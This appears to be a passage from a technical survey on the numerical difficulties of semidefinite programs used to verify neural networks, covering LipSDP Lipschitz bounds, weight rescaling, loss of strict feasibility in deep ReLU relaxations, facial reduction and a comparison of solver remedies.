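In LipSDP the first block is $I$, and the block below it is $-\tfrac12\Lambda_1W_1$. Eliminating the first block therefore leaves $\Lambda_1-\tfrac14\Lambda_1W_1W_1^\top\Lambda_1$ in the second position. Nothing further down changes, because the rest of the first column is zero. Repeating the step gives the recursion

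$$M_0=I,\qquad M_i=\Lambda_i-\tfrac14\,\Lambda_iW_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top\Lambda_i \quad (i=1,\dots,N-1).$$

The matrices $M_i$ are the pivots. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that the large matrix is positive definite if and only if $M_1,\dots,M_{N-2}$ and the last block, $M_{N-1}-F\,W_N^\top W_N$, are all positive definite. Splitting the condition into these smaller ones therefore loses no accuracy.

Once the multipliers are fixed, the last block determines the best $F$. Xu and Sivaranjani compute its reciprocal,

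$$\frac1F=\sigma_{\max}\bigl(W_N^\top W_NM_{N-1}^{-1}\bigr),$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. Computing $F$ first would mean inverting $W_N^\top W_N$, which may be singular. For example, a classifier with 100 neurons in its last hidden layer and 10 outputs has a $100\times100$ matrix $W_N^\top W_N$ of rank at most 10. The pivot $M_{N-1}$ is positive definite and so has an inverse, though if some of its eigenvalues are tiny the inverse is large and magnifies any error in them.

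The pivots also have a direct meaning. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* derives the recursion by completing the square and reads each pivot as a way of measuring length. If two inputs differ by $\Delta x$ and the outputs of hidden layer $i$ differ by $\Delta z_i$, then

$$\Delta z_i^\top M_i\,\Delta z_i\;\le\;\Delta z_{i-1}^\top M_{i-1}\,\Delta z_{i-1}\;\le\;\dots\;\le\;\|\Delta x\|^2.$$

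The measured length of a difference never grows from one layer to the next, so if the network stretches the difference, the pivot $M_i$ must shrink. If the network up to layer $i$ has Lipschitz constant $L_i$, the inequality implies that $M_i$ has an eigenvalue of at most $1/L_i^2$, whatever multipliers the solver picks. The smallest eigenvalue of the whole LipSDP matrix is never larger than that of any pivot, so it is also at most $1/L_i^2$.

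### A chain of single neurons

Take a network with one input, one neuron in each hidden layer and one output, where all $N$ weights equal $w>0$. With ReLU activations and no biases, a positive input simply grows by a factor of $w$ at every layer, and the Lipschitz constant is $w^N$. The recursion becomes

$$M_i=\lambda_i-\frac{w^2\lambda_i^2}{4M_{i-1}}.$$

As in the two-weight network, the right-hand side is a parabola, with its peak at $\lambda_i=2M_{i-1}/w^2$, where $M_i=M_{i-1}/w^2$. A larger pivot at one layer allows a larger one at the next, so the best choice is to take the peak every time. Starting from $M_0=1$, this gives

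$$M_i=w^{-2i},\qquad \lambda_i=2w^{-2i},\qquad F=w^{-2N}.$$

The bound $1/\sqrt F=w^N$ is exact, but the pivots shrink quickly with depth when $w$ is above 1. With $w=10$ the eighth pivot is $10^{-16}$, about the rounding unit of double precision. With $w=2$ the pivots reach that level after 26 hidden layers. Weights below 1 make the pivots grow instead, and with $w=0.1$ the eighth pivot is $10^{16}$.

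Floating-point arithmetic stores $10^{-16}$ as accurately as 1, and computing the chain's pivots one after the other with the recursion would be accurate to about 15 digits. The difficulty comes from operations whose error depends on the largest number present. An eigenvalue routine, for example, typically makes an error of about $10^{-16}$ times the largest eigenvalue. The first entry of the LipSDP matrix is 1, so the computed sign of an eigenvalue near $10^{-16}$ is unreliable. A solver's absolute tolerance causes the same problem for much larger eigenvalues.

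The correction for a negative eigenvalue shows how tight the tolerance would have to be. If the smallest eigenvalue is $-\varepsilon$, the proven bound on $L^2$ grows by a factor of $1+\varepsilon(1+\sum_iL_i^2)$. For the chain, $L_i=w^i$ and

$$1+\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}w^{2i}=\frac{w^{2N}-1}{w^2-1}.$$

With $w=10$, keeping the error in $L$ below 1% requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most about $2\times10^{-2N}$. For two layers of weights, this limit is $2\times10^{-4}$, which SCS's default tolerance of $10^{-4}$ just meets. For four layers, it is $2\times10^{-8}$, the same as the error MOSEK's default settings allow in each entry of the matrix. For nine layers, it is $2\times10^{-18}$, which is too small for an eigenvalue computation in double precision to resolve.

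Renegar's condition number gives the same picture. Suppose we ask only whether the program has a solution with $F\ge0$. The constant part of the last diagonal entry is zero. Changing it to $-\delta$ turns the final condition into

$$M_{N-1}-\delta-Fw^2\ge0.$$

The largest possible $M_{N-1}$ is $w^{-2(N-1)}$, so for any $\delta$ above this value the program is infeasible. The distance to ill-posedness is therefore at most $w^{-2(N-1)}$. The data include the number $w^2$, the coefficient of $F$, and so

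$$C\;\ge\;\frac{w^2}{w^{-2(N-1)}}=w^{2N}=L^2.$$

For eight layers with $w=10$, the condition number is at least $10^{16}$.

The Lipschitz constant of this chain is still easy to compute, and changing one weight by 0.1% changes $L$ by 0.1%. But Renegar's definition also allows changes to the program's data that no choice of weights could produce, such as the harmful change to the zero entry. The ill-conditioning comes from how LipSDP represents the chain, so a different representation can remove it.

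### Dividing out the scale

The remedy is to divide each weight matrix by a positive number, solve the program for the smaller weights and multiply the bound back. Write $\hat W_i=W_i/s_i$ and let $p_i=s_1s_2\cdots s_i$ be the product of the first $i$ divisors. Let $M$ be the LipSDP matrix of the original network and define

$$T=\operatorname{diag}(I,\;p_1I,\;p_2I,\;\dots,\;p_{N-1}I).$$

Multiplying $M$ by $T$ on both sides has the following effect on its blocks:

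- The diagonal block $\Lambda_i$ becomes $p_i^2\Lambda_i$.
- The block $-\tfrac12\Lambda_iW_i$ becomes $-\tfrac12p_ip_{i-1}\Lambda_iW_i$. Since $W_i=s_i\hat W_i$ and $p_{i-1}s_i=p_i$, this equals $-\tfrac12(p_i^2\Lambda_i)\hat W_i$.
- The term $F\,W_N^\top W_N$ becomes $p_{N-1}^2F\,W_N^\top W_N=(p_N^2F)\,\hat W_N^\top\hat W_N$.

So $TMT$ is exactly the LipSDP matrix for the weights $\hat W_i$, with multipliers $\hat\Lambda_i=p_i^2\Lambda_i$ and objective $\hat F=p_N^2F$. A change from $M$ to $TMT$ with an invertible $T$ is called a congruence. It preserves the sign of the quadratic form, because $v^\top TMTv=(Tv)^\top M(Tv)$ and $Tv$ runs through all vectors as $v$ does. One matrix is therefore positive semidefinite exactly when the other is, and every certificate for one program gives a certificate for the other. The bounds are related by

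$$L=\frac1{\sqrt F}=\frac{p_N}{\sqrt{\hat F}}=p_N\hat L.$$

The pivots change to $\hat M_i=p_i^2M_i$. In the chain, choosing $s_i=w$ makes every pivot equal to 1. For four layers with $w=10$, the matrix at the optimum changes from

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&-0.1&0&0\\-0.1&0.02&-0.001&0\\0&-0.001&0.0002&-0.00001\\0&0&-0.00001&0.000001\end{bmatrix}
\quad\text{to}\quad
\begin{bmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&2&-1&0\\0&-1&2&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

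Both matrices have one zero eigenvalue, as they must at the optimum. In the rescaled matrix, the next smallest eigenvalue is $2-2\cos(\pi/N)$, which is 0.59 for four layers and 0.12 for nine. It still falls with depth, but only as $1/N^2$. After rescaling, keeping the error in $L$ to 1% requires a tolerance of about $0.02/N$, or 0.002 for nine layers, which default solver settings easily meet.

The argument does not use any special property of ReLU, because LipSDP describes the activation only by its slope range. Rescaling the weights of a tanh network therefore also divides its LipSDP bound by exactly $p_N$, even though the rescaled network is a different function whose true Lipschitz constant need not change by the same factor.

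Dividing the weights by an arbitrary number introduces rounding errors, which matter if the result is to be a strict proof. Dividing by a power of two avoids these errors because it changes only the exponent of a floating-point number, unless the result is too small to store normally. Dividing each weight of 10 by 8 gives 1.25 and raises the eighth pivot from $10^{-16}$ to 0.028.

For general matrices, the natural divisor is the spectral norm or a power of two close to it. With $s_i=\|W_i\|$, the product $p_N$ is the norm-product bound. LipSDP's optimal bound is never larger than this, so the optimal $\hat F$ is at least 1, which makes MOSEK's gap test relative. For the network with two weights of 100, $\hat F=1$, and a gap of $10^{-8}$ changes the bound of 10,000 by only 0.00005.

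It is safer to rescale the weights before calling the solver. A solver can balance the rows of a linear constraint automatically, but multiplying the entries of a semidefinite matrix by arbitrary factors could make it indefinite. Rescaling by a diagonal congruence keeps the matrix semidefinite because it multiplies each row and the corresponding column by the same factor.

### The same chain in other forms

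Changing the form of the program does not remove the need for rescaling. Syed and Hu's form minimises $\gamma=L^2$. Its recursion has slightly different constants but gives the same pivots, $w^{-2i}$, and the last step requires $\gamma\ge w^2/w^{-2(N-1)}=w^{2N}$. For nine layers with $w=10$, the same matrix must contain both $10^{-16}$ and $10^{18}$.

Fazlyab and colleagues minimise $\rho=L^2$, which sits in the first block. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) also starts its layer-by-layer implementation from this block, with $T_0=\rho I$. The pivots in this form are $\rho$ times those in the $F$ form, so they fall from $10^{18}$ to 100. An absolute tolerance of $10^{-8}$ would then be harmless if the solver could reach it, but the rounding errors are also $\rho$ times larger.

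The table compares the forms for nine layers with $w=10$, where $L=10^9$. The fourth column gives the largest eigenvalue error that keeps the bound on $L$ within 1%, and the last column gives the typical rounding error of an eigenvalue routine.

| Form | Best objective | Pivots $M_0$ to $M_8$ | Error allowed | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise $F$ | $10^{-18}$ | $1$ to $10^{-16}$ | $2\times10^{-18}$ | about $10^{-16}$ |
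| Minimise $\gamma$, last block | $10^{18}$ | $1$ to $10^{-16}$ | $2\times10^{-18}$ | about $100$ |
| Minimise $\rho$, first block | $10^{18}$ | $10^{18}$ to $100$ | $2$ | about $100$ |
| Maximise $\hat F$ after rescaling | $1$ | all $1$ | $0.002$ | about $4\times10^{-16}$ |

In the $F$ and $\rho$ forms, the rounding error is about 50 times what the bound can tolerate. The $\gamma$ form is far worse, because its one huge entry raises the rounding error of the whole matrix without enlarging the small pivots. Once the weights are rescaled, $F$, $\gamma$ and $\rho$ all equal 1, so the choice of form hardly matters.

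### Why ill-conditioned weight matrices still cause trouble

Dividing a weight matrix by a scalar changes its norm but not its condition number. In the earlier network with two separate paths, the weights are 10 and 1 on the first path and 1 and 10 on the second, so both weight matrices have spectral norm 10 and condition number 10. After division by 10, the best multipliers are 2 and 200, and the pivot has diagonal entries 1 and 100. Scaling by any other scalar multiplies both entries equally, so their ratio remains 100. If the large weights were 10,000 instead of 10, the ratio would be $10^8$.

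Rescaling each neuron separately would fix this example but not every network, because the directions that a matrix stretches most and least are usually mixtures of many neurons.

For any network, one can work out how unevenly scaled the pivots have to be. Let $b$ be the largest eigenvalue of $W_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top$, with unit eigenvector $v$, and write $t=v^\top\Lambda_iv$. The recursion gives

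$$v^\top M_iv\;\le\;t-\tfrac14bt^2\;\le\;\frac1b.$$

Since $b$ is at least $\|W_i\|^2/\lambda_{\max}(M_{i-1})$, it follows that

$$\lambda_{\min}(M_i)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{\max}(M_{i-1})}{\|W_i\|^2},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The last block also requires $\lambda_{\max}(M_{N-1})\ge F\|W_N\|^2$. Let $\kappa_i=\lambda_{\max}(M_i)/\lambda_{\min}(M_i)$ be the condition number of the $i$-th pivot. Combining the inequalities for all layers yields

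$$\kappa_1\kappa_2\cdots\kappa_{N-1}\;\ge\;F\,\|W_1\|^2\cdots\|W_N\|^2=\left(\frac{\text{norm-product bound}}{L}\right)^2,$$

where $L$ is the bound that the certificate proves. In the two-path example, the norm product is 100 and $L=10$, so the single pivot must have a condition number of at least 100, which is exactly what it has. Dividing the layers by scalars does not change either side of this inequality.

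A certificate that greatly improves on the norm product therefore requires badly conditioned pivots, or many moderately conditioned ones. For Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, whose norm product was about 1,100 times too large, a certificate close to the true constant would require pivot condition numbers whose product is about 1.3 million, or 4 to 5 per pivot if spread evenly over the layers. Each inverse in the recursion can multiply the previous pivot's relative error by roughly that pivot's condition number, so in the worst case the computation loses about six of the sixteen digits.

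LipSDP is most likely to improve on the norm product when the weight matrices are ill-conditioned. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* proves a version of this for networks with linear activations whose weight matrices multiply to the identity. Such a network has Lipschitz constant 1, but the norm product equals 1 only if every weight matrix has condition number 1. So the networks that gain most from LipSDP are often the ones for which scalar rescaling is least sufficient.

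### Trained networks

Measured values are scarce, and most are products over all layers. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* describes a ReLU network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs, trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. The norm product is 26.78, an average of about 3 for each of the three weight matrices. ECLipsE, Xu and Sivaranjani's layer-by-layer method, gives a bound of 17.88. By the inequality above, the condition numbers of the two pivots must multiply to at least 2.2, which is harmless. Even so, the experiment ran SCS with a tolerance of $10^{-9}$, far below the default, and allowed up to 200,000 iterations.

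In Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, the average spectral norm is about 2.7 per layer. These averages suggest that trained networks can have spectral norms well above 1 but far below 10. With a norm of 3 at every layer, the pivots of the norm-product certificate could shrink ninefold per layer and would reach the rounding unit at about the seventeenth layer. So scale is not a serious obstacle for networks like the MNIST classifier, but it can become one at a few dozen layers if nobody rescales the weights.

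A related difficulty appears when people use the pivots to design networks. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) chooses the weights so that every pivot is positive definite, which guarantees a chosen Lipschitz bound from the start. It factors the matrix inequality as $LDL^\top$, where $L$ is a lower triangular matrix (not the Lipschitz constant) and $D$ holds the pivots. The simplest version sets all multipliers to 1 and builds each layer from a freely trainable matrix $V_i$. The pivot after a hidden layer is then $2(I+V_iV_i^\top)^{-1}$. Each pivot depends on only one trainable matrix, so the pivots do not shrink from layer to layer as they do in the chain.

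Juston and colleagues' main construction is a residual network, in which a skip connection carries a block's input past its inner layers. They write that this network is numerically unstable when deep without more robust routines for updating the Cholesky factors (triangular square roots of matrices). They do not report how the instability shows up or at what depth, and their experiments use four hidden layers.

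One plausible cause is a product that arises from the skip connection. The connection links the first and last blocks of the matrix inequality, and eliminating the layers between them produces a product with one factor per layer. In this parameterisation, an inner factor can multiply a vector's length by up to $\sqrt{1+\|V\|^2}$, where $V$ is the trainable matrix of the previous layer. If these matrices have norm 10, the product can grow about tenfold per layer. The construction then multiplies this product by its own transpose, adds an identity matrix and computes a Cholesky factor of the sum. The sum can therefore contain both numbers that grow about a hundredfold per layer and numbers of order one, much as in the unscaled chain.

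## Programs that lose their interior as networks get deeper

Rescaling works for the chain of single neurons because the rescaled program has feasible matrices whose eigenvalues are all well above zero. A program with a positive definite feasible matrix is strictly feasible, meaning it satisfies Slater's condition. In some semidefinite programs, every feasible matrix has a zero eigenvalue at any scale, so the feasible set lies entirely on the boundary of the semidefinite cone. These programs are ill-posed because an arbitrarily small change in their data can leave them without a solution or make the optimum infinite.

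Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* that one family of semidefinite programs for verifying networks comes closer to having no interior as the networks get deeper. In their experiments, solvers began to fail at about ten layers.

### Two small programs without an interior

Consider the program

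$$\text{minimise } x \quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{bmatrix} x & 1\\ 1 & y\end{bmatrix}\succeq 0.$$

The determinant condition is $xy\ge1$. Increasing $y$ allows $x$ to be arbitrarily close to 0, but $x=0$ is impossible. The optimal value is therefore 0, and no solution attains it. A solver can only keep increasing $y$ until it meets a tolerance.

The cause lies in the dual program, which is to maximise $2t$ subject to

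$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -t\\ -t & 0\end{bmatrix}\succeq 0.$$

The zero in the corner forces $t=0$, so the dual has only one feasible matrix. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0, so the dual is not strictly feasible. If a rounding error changes the corner entry to $10^{-8}$, then $t$ can rise to $10^{-4}$ and the optimum becomes $2\times10^{-4}$, an error 20,000 times as large as the rounding error. If the entry becomes $-10^{-8}$, the dual has no feasible matrix and the original problem is unbounded.

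In this example, the two optimal values still agree. A theorem of Renegar's, quoted in *How to generate weakly infeasible semidefinite programs via Lasserre's relaxations* (Waki, 2011), guarantees this whenever at least one of the two programs is strictly feasible. To ensure that both programs also attain their optimum, one normally requires both to be strictly feasible.

When neither is, the values can differ. Fix $y=0$ in the matrix above and ask only whether a suitable $x$ exists, with a zero objective. None does, because the determinant is $-1$ for every $x$, and by convention the minimum of an infeasible program is $+\infty$. The dual now requires

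$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & -t\\ -t & -s\end{bmatrix}\succeq 0,$$

which again forces $t=0$ and gives the value 0. The difference between the two optimal values is the duality gap, and here it is infinite. A gap between the optimal values can keep an interior-point solver from ever passing its stopping test.

The infeasible program is also hard to recognise. With $y=10^{-8}$ and $x=10^8$, the matrix is positive semidefinite and violates the constraint $y=0$ by only $10^{-8}$. Waki calls a program weakly infeasible if it has no solution but positive semidefinite matrices come arbitrarily close to satisfying its constraints. Such a program is feasible to within a solver tolerance of $10^{-8}$.

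### What solvers return

The clearest evidence of what happens in practice comes from polynomial optimisation. One can prove that a polynomial never falls below some number by subtracting the number and writing the difference as a sum of squares of polynomials. Finding the largest number for which this works is an SDP. Allowing squares of higher degree gives a sequence of larger SDPs, each with a bound at least as good as the one before.

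Waki, Nakata and Muramatsu (2012), in *Strange behaviors of interior-point methods for solving semidefinite programming problems*, studied a sequence of SDPs for a polynomial problem in one variable. The values returned by the solvers converged to the true minimum of the polynomial problem, although the exact optimal values of the SDPs were much lower. On the download page for these SDPs, Waki (2013) reports that SeDuMi, SDPA, CSDP and SDPT3 all return 1, although the correct value is 0. SDPA-GMP, a version of SDPA that computes with many more digits than double precision, returns 0.

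Waki's 2011 example minimises $-x-y$ subject to $x\ge0.5$, $y\ge0.5$ and $xy\le0.5$. The minimum is $-1.5$. Waki proves that every SDP in the sequence is weakly infeasible, so none of them gives a lower bound. SeDuMi nevertheless returned $-1.5$ to eight digits for several of them, with standard error measures below $10^{-8}$ and no warning. SDPA also returned values near $-1.5$ for most of the sequence, but with its slower, more cautious settings it detected infeasibility from the fifth program onwards.

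*In SDP Relaxations, Inaccurate Solvers Do Robust Optimization* (Lasserre and Magron, 2018) explains why the wrong answers look so good. The solver satisfies the equality constraints only approximately, so in effect it solves the problem for a slightly different polynomial, the one within the tolerance that gives the highest value. The paper's example is $x^2y^2(x^2+y^2-1)+1/27$. Its minimum is 0, but subtracting a constant never makes it a sum of squares, so the exact SDP value is $-\infty$. With squares of high enough degree, a double-precision solver returns about $-10^{-4}$ and the four minimising points to about four digits. Adding a tiny multiple of $1+x^{16}+y^{16}$ makes the polynomial a sum of squares, and the solver's constraint errors have the same effect.

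This error happens to help someone who wants to know the minimum, but it is a serious fault when the goal is a proof, because the SDP has no certificate for the value that the solver returned. The Lipschitz bound of 10,541 for the two-weight network is likewise true but unproven.

Solvers can also err in the other direction. Kočvara (2026), in *Failure Modes of Interior-Point SDP Solvers on Moment–SOS Hierarchies*, compared MOSEK and CSDP with an extended-precision solver on a sequence whose exact optima are known. At order 45, the largest program in the comparison, the exact value is $-0.00052$, but MOSEK returned $-0.0040$, a needlessly weak lower bound. The computed values shrank smoothly along the sequence, as if converging, but at the wrong rate. Kočvara links this failure to growing ill-conditioning but does not test whether the programs have an interior. He also warns that a small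 difference between the primal and dual objectives does not show that either is accurate.

### Facial reduction

If an ill-posed program has a solution, one can in principle rewrite it as a smaller program that is strictly feasible. *A Primal Approach to Facial Reduction for SDP Relaxations of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) illustrates this with two-by-two positive semidefinite matrices that must satisfy $X_{22}=0$. If a positive semidefinite matrix has a zero on its diagonal, the rest of that row and column must also be zero, so $X_{12}=0$. Deleting the second row and column leaves a one-by-one program in which $X_{11}$ can be any positive number.

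In larger programs, the zero eigenvalue usually belongs to a mixture of many coordinates. Suppose the constraints are $\operatorname{tr}(A_jX)=b_j$ for $j=1,\dots,m$. A step of facial reduction, as *Face Structure in Partial Facial Reduction of Semidefinite Relaxations of Binary Programs* (2026) sets it out, looks for numbers $y_j$ such that

$$W=\sum_j y_jA_j\succeq0,\qquad W\ne0,\qquad \sum_j b_jy_j=0.$$

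Every feasible $X$ then satisfies $\operatorname{tr}(WX)=0$. Since both matrices are positive semidefinite, $X$ must vanish in all directions where $W$ is positive, so one can remove these directions from the program. The remaining matrices form a face of the semidefinite cone, hence the name. In the two-by-two example, $W$ has a 1 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere.

After one step, the smaller program may still lack an interior, in which case the search is repeated. Linear programs need at most one step. *On the Singularity Degree of Shor Relaxations for 0-1 Programs* (2026) describes an SDP with an $n\times n$ matrix that needs $n$ steps, because each diagonal entry can be identified as zero only after the one below it has been removed. Every step requires solving another semidefinite problem and deciding which eigenvalues of $W$ are exactly zero, and in floating-point arithmetic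 a wrong decision affects all later steps.

The method in *Partial facial reduction* (2014) needs less computation because it searches for $W$ in a simpler set of matrices that approximates the semidefinite cone, but it may stop before the program is strictly feasible. Even after complete facial reduction, the other program in the primal-dual pair may still lack an interior, which can cause trouble for interior-point methods, according to *Solving SDP Completely with an Interior Point Oracle* (2015).

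### Checking one label

The programs that Ueda and colleagues studied check whether a network's label for a single image $\bar x$ can change when each pixel moves by at most $\rho$; they do not compute a Lipschitz constant. The possible images form a box around $\bar x$. For each competing class, one minimises the predicted class's score minus the competitor's score over the box. If the minimum is positive for every competitor, the label cannot change.

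The difficulty is again the ReLU. For a neuron with input $v$ and output $z$, the conditions

$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge v,\qquad z(z-v)=0$$

hold exactly when $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$. The product in the last condition makes the problem nonconvex. To remove it, one treats each product as a new unknown. For a network with one input $x$ and one neuron with $v=wx+b$, the unknowns form the matrix

$$P=\begin{bmatrix}1&x&z\\x&X&Y\\z&Y&Z\end{bmatrix}.$$

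For actual activations, $X=x^2$, $Y=xz$ and $Z=z^2$, and $P$ has rank one. The relaxation keeps $P\succeq0$ and drops the rank condition. The ReLU equation becomes $Z=wY+bz$, which is linear in the unknowns. If the input lies between $l_0$ and $u_0$, then $(x-l_0)(x-u_0)\le0$, which becomes $X\le(l_0+u_0)x-l_0u_0$. Most versions of the program add a similar constraint for each hidden neuron, with bounds $l$ and $u$ from a fast approximate method. For a larger network, $P$ has one row for each input and neuron, plus one for the constant 1.

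This program differs from LipSDP. Its unknowns stand for activations and their products, the biases appear in it, and a solution concerns one image and one competing label. In LipSDP, the unknowns are $F$ and the multipliers, the biases do not appear, and a solution bounds the output change for every pair of inputs. The matrices in the two programs obey different constraints, so a proof that $P$ can never be positive definite would not prove the same for LipSDP's matrix.

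### Measuring the interior

To test for strict feasibility, Ueda and colleagues solve a second SDP. For constraints $\operatorname{tr}(A_jP)=b_j$, the test is to maximise $\lambda$ subject to

$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl(A_j(X+\lambda I)\bigr)=b_j\ \text{ for all } j,\qquad X\succeq0.$$

The matrix $P=X+\lambda I$ satisfies the original constraints, and its smallest eigenvalue is at least $\lambda$. The optimal $\lambda$ is therefore the largest value that the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix can take. The program is strictly feasible exactly when this optimum is positive.

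They trained fully connected ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. At each depth, they paired five networks with different random seeds with ten images, giving 50 instances per dataset. They shrank the images to 5×5 pixels to make it practical to run SDPA-GMP with 512-bit numbers (about 154 decimal digits). Before solving, they ran α-CROWN, a fast bound-propagation method, and deleted every neuron that it proved inactive throughout the box.

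| Layers | MNIST, solved | MNIST, mean best $\lambda$ | Fashion-MNIST, solved | Fashion-MNIST, mean best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | $2.1\times10^{-5}$ | 100% | $5.8\times10^{-5}$ |
| 4 | 98% | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ | 100% | $4.9\times10^{-6}$ |
| 6 | 98% | $8.1\times10^{-8}$ | 98% | $1.6\times10^{-7}$ |
| 8 | 98% | $3.5\times10^{-9}$ | 94% | $5.0\times10^{-9}$ |
| 10 | 18% | $-4.1\times10^{-10}$ | 26% | $-2.6\times10^{-10}$ |
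| 12 | 2% | $-8.3\times10^{-10}$ | 4% | $-6.9\times10^{-10}$ |
| 16 | 0% | $-1.2\times10^{-9}$ | 0% | $-9.4\times10^{-10}$ |

Ueda and colleagues conclude that from ten layers on, the programs almost always lack an interior, but the negative values in their table are inaccurate. In the label-verification program, the matrix built from the network's real activations on $\bar x$ is always feasible and shows that the best $\lambda$ is at least zero, so a negative value is off by at least its own size. At 154 digits of precision, rounding is an unlikely cause, and the solver probably stopped before converging. The table also gives an average for 16 layers, where the solver finished on no instance, so the averages must include unfinished runs.

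On MNIST, the best $\lambda$ falls by a factor of 12 to 23 for every two layers added, up to eight layers. At that rate, it would be positive but around $10^{-10}$ at ten layers, too small to distinguish from zero given errors of the size in the table. In another experiment, they removed the ReLU equations from the program and repeated the test. Removing constraints cannot lower the best $\lambda$, yet it averaged $10^{-10}$ at ten layers, $9\times10^{-13}$ at twelve and $6\times10^{-16}$ at sixteen. The best $\lambda$ in the full program should therefore be no more than about $6\times10^{-16}$ at sixteen layers. Whether it is exactly zero makes no practical difference in double precision, where rounding errors are about as large.

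Ueda and colleagues also tested four networks from earlier verification research, each with 100 neurons per layer, this time using ordinary double-precision SDPA and a single instance per network. The three two-layer networks gave $\lambda=1.1\times10^{-4}$, $5.3\times10^{-5}$ and $-1.3\times10^{-5}$, and the nine-layer network gave $-1.8\times10^{-4}$. They interpreted these results as the same loss of interior in every network, whatever the training method, but the data do not support so broad a conclusion. The value $-1.8\times10^{-4}$ implies an error larger than any of the other three results, and the two positive values exceed the $2.1\times10^{-5}$ found for the small two-layer MNIST networks, whose programs are strictly feasible by the same test.

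### Why depth removes the interior

Adding a layer to a network of any size never raises the best $\lambda$. If we delete the rows and columns of the tenth layer from a feasible matrix for a network with ten hidden layers, the remaining matrix satisfies all the constraints for the first nine. Deleting rows and the matching columns of a symmetric matrix never lowers its smallest eigenvalue, so the best $\lambda$ for nine layers is at least as large as for ten. This argument does not determine how fast $\lambda$ shrinks with depth.

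Ueda and colleagues give two further reasons, the first of which is inactive neurons. If a neuron's upper bound is $u=0$, its bound constraint forces the diagonal entry $Z$ to be zero, and $P$ has a zero eigenvalue, as in the two-by-two example with $X_{22}=0$. Deleting the neuron is a manual facial reduction. They point out that no fast method finds all inactive neurons, and argue that even one left in the program leaves it with no interior.

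Their proof covers only neurons whose computed bound is zero, however, and the preprocessing has already deleted these. Take a neuron with $v=x-2$ and an input between $-1$ and 1. It never fires. Without any bounds on $z$, the matrix

$$P=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0.05\\0&0.9&0.5\\0.05&0.5&0.4\end{bmatrix}$$

satisfies the relaxed constraints, since $Z=Y-2z$ and $X\le1$, and its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.09. The relaxation is loose enough to treat the neuron as if it sometimes fired. If α-CROWN supplies the slightly loose bounds $l=0$ and $u=0.1$, an interior still exists, but no feasible matrix has a smallest eigenvalue above 0.0006. With $u=0.001$, the limit is about $6\times10^{-8}$. An undetected inactive neuron thus makes the interior thin, and a more accurate bound makes it thinner.

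The same effect occurs for every bounded neuron. If its output lies between $l$ and $u$, then $Z-z^2\le(z-l)(u-z)$, which is at most $\bigl(\tfrac{u-l}2\bigr)^2$. Evaluating the quadratic form of $P$ on the vector with $-z$ in the first place and 1 in the neuron's place gives exactly $Z-z^2$, and this vector has length at least 1. Therefore

$$\lambda_{\min}(P)\le\Bigl(\frac{u-l}{2}\Bigr)^2.$$

The inequality also holds for the pixels, so a box with $\rho=0.01$ limits the best $\lambda$ to $10^{-4}$ in a network of any depth. A small $\lambda$ can therefore result from the user's choice of a small box.

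The other reason that Ueda and colleagues give is a theorem about the weights. Write $\tilde w_j$ for the weights of a neuron together with its bias, and let $T_i$ be their bound on the sum of squared activations in layer $i$. The bounds satisfy

$$T_{i+1}=(1+T_i)\,\|\tilde W_i\|_F^2,$$

where $\tilde W_i$ contains the $\tilde w_j$ of the next layer as its rows and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The theorem limits $\lambda_{\min}(P)$ to the smallest value of $(1+T_i)\|\tilde w_j\|^2$ over all neurons. A neuron with almost no weights and bias therefore forces a small eigenvalue, and a deeper network has more neurons among which one may be like this.

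The theorem is correct but too weak to explain the measurements. Since $1+T_i$ is at least 1, the theorem gives a limit of $10^{-9}$ only if some neuron has $\|\tilde w_j\|$ below about $3\times10^{-5}$. If every neuron has $\|\tilde w_j\|=1$, the limit is at least 1 at every depth. The experiment remains the main evidence for a roughly twentyfold loss per two layers.

### Five remedies

Having found that the ReLU equations and the neuron bounds affect feasibility most, Ueda and colleagues tried five changes to the program:

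- ε-SDP lets the relaxed product $z(z-v)$ differ from zero by up to 0.01. This enlarges the feasible set but also admits activations that the network cannot produce, so the bound on the score difference gets weaker.
- LeakySDP allows the output of an inactive neuron to fall slightly below zero, down to 0.01 times its input. The bound becomes only a little weaker.
- D-Scale multiplies the rows and columns of the matrices by positive numbers derived from the neurons' upper bounds. In exact arithmetic the program is equivalent to the original, so nothing is lost.
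- W-Scale divides each layer's weights and biases by the length of the layer's smallest row and compensates in the last layer. As printed, the formula preserves the output only for networks without biases, since a bias also has to absorb the factors of all earlier layers.
- B-Remove deletes the bounds on the hidden neurons and keeps those on the input. It gives up whatever these bounds contributed to the tightness of the relaxation.

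They tested these on MNIST at full resolution, again with 20 neurons per layer, five networks per depth and ten images. The solver was ordinary SDPA, and an instance counted as solved if the primal and dual objectives came within $10^{-6}$ of each other. For comparison they ran SDP-IP, the original verifier of this kind, and LayerSDP, which exploits the layer structure and adds linear constraints. At two, four and six layers every method solved at least 98% of the instances. The differences appear at greater depth:

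| Method | 8 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Remove | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| ε-SDP | 100% | 100% | 78% | 24% |
| D-Scale | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| W-Scale | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| LeakySDP | 82% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| SDP-IP | 98% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| LayerSDP | 82% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

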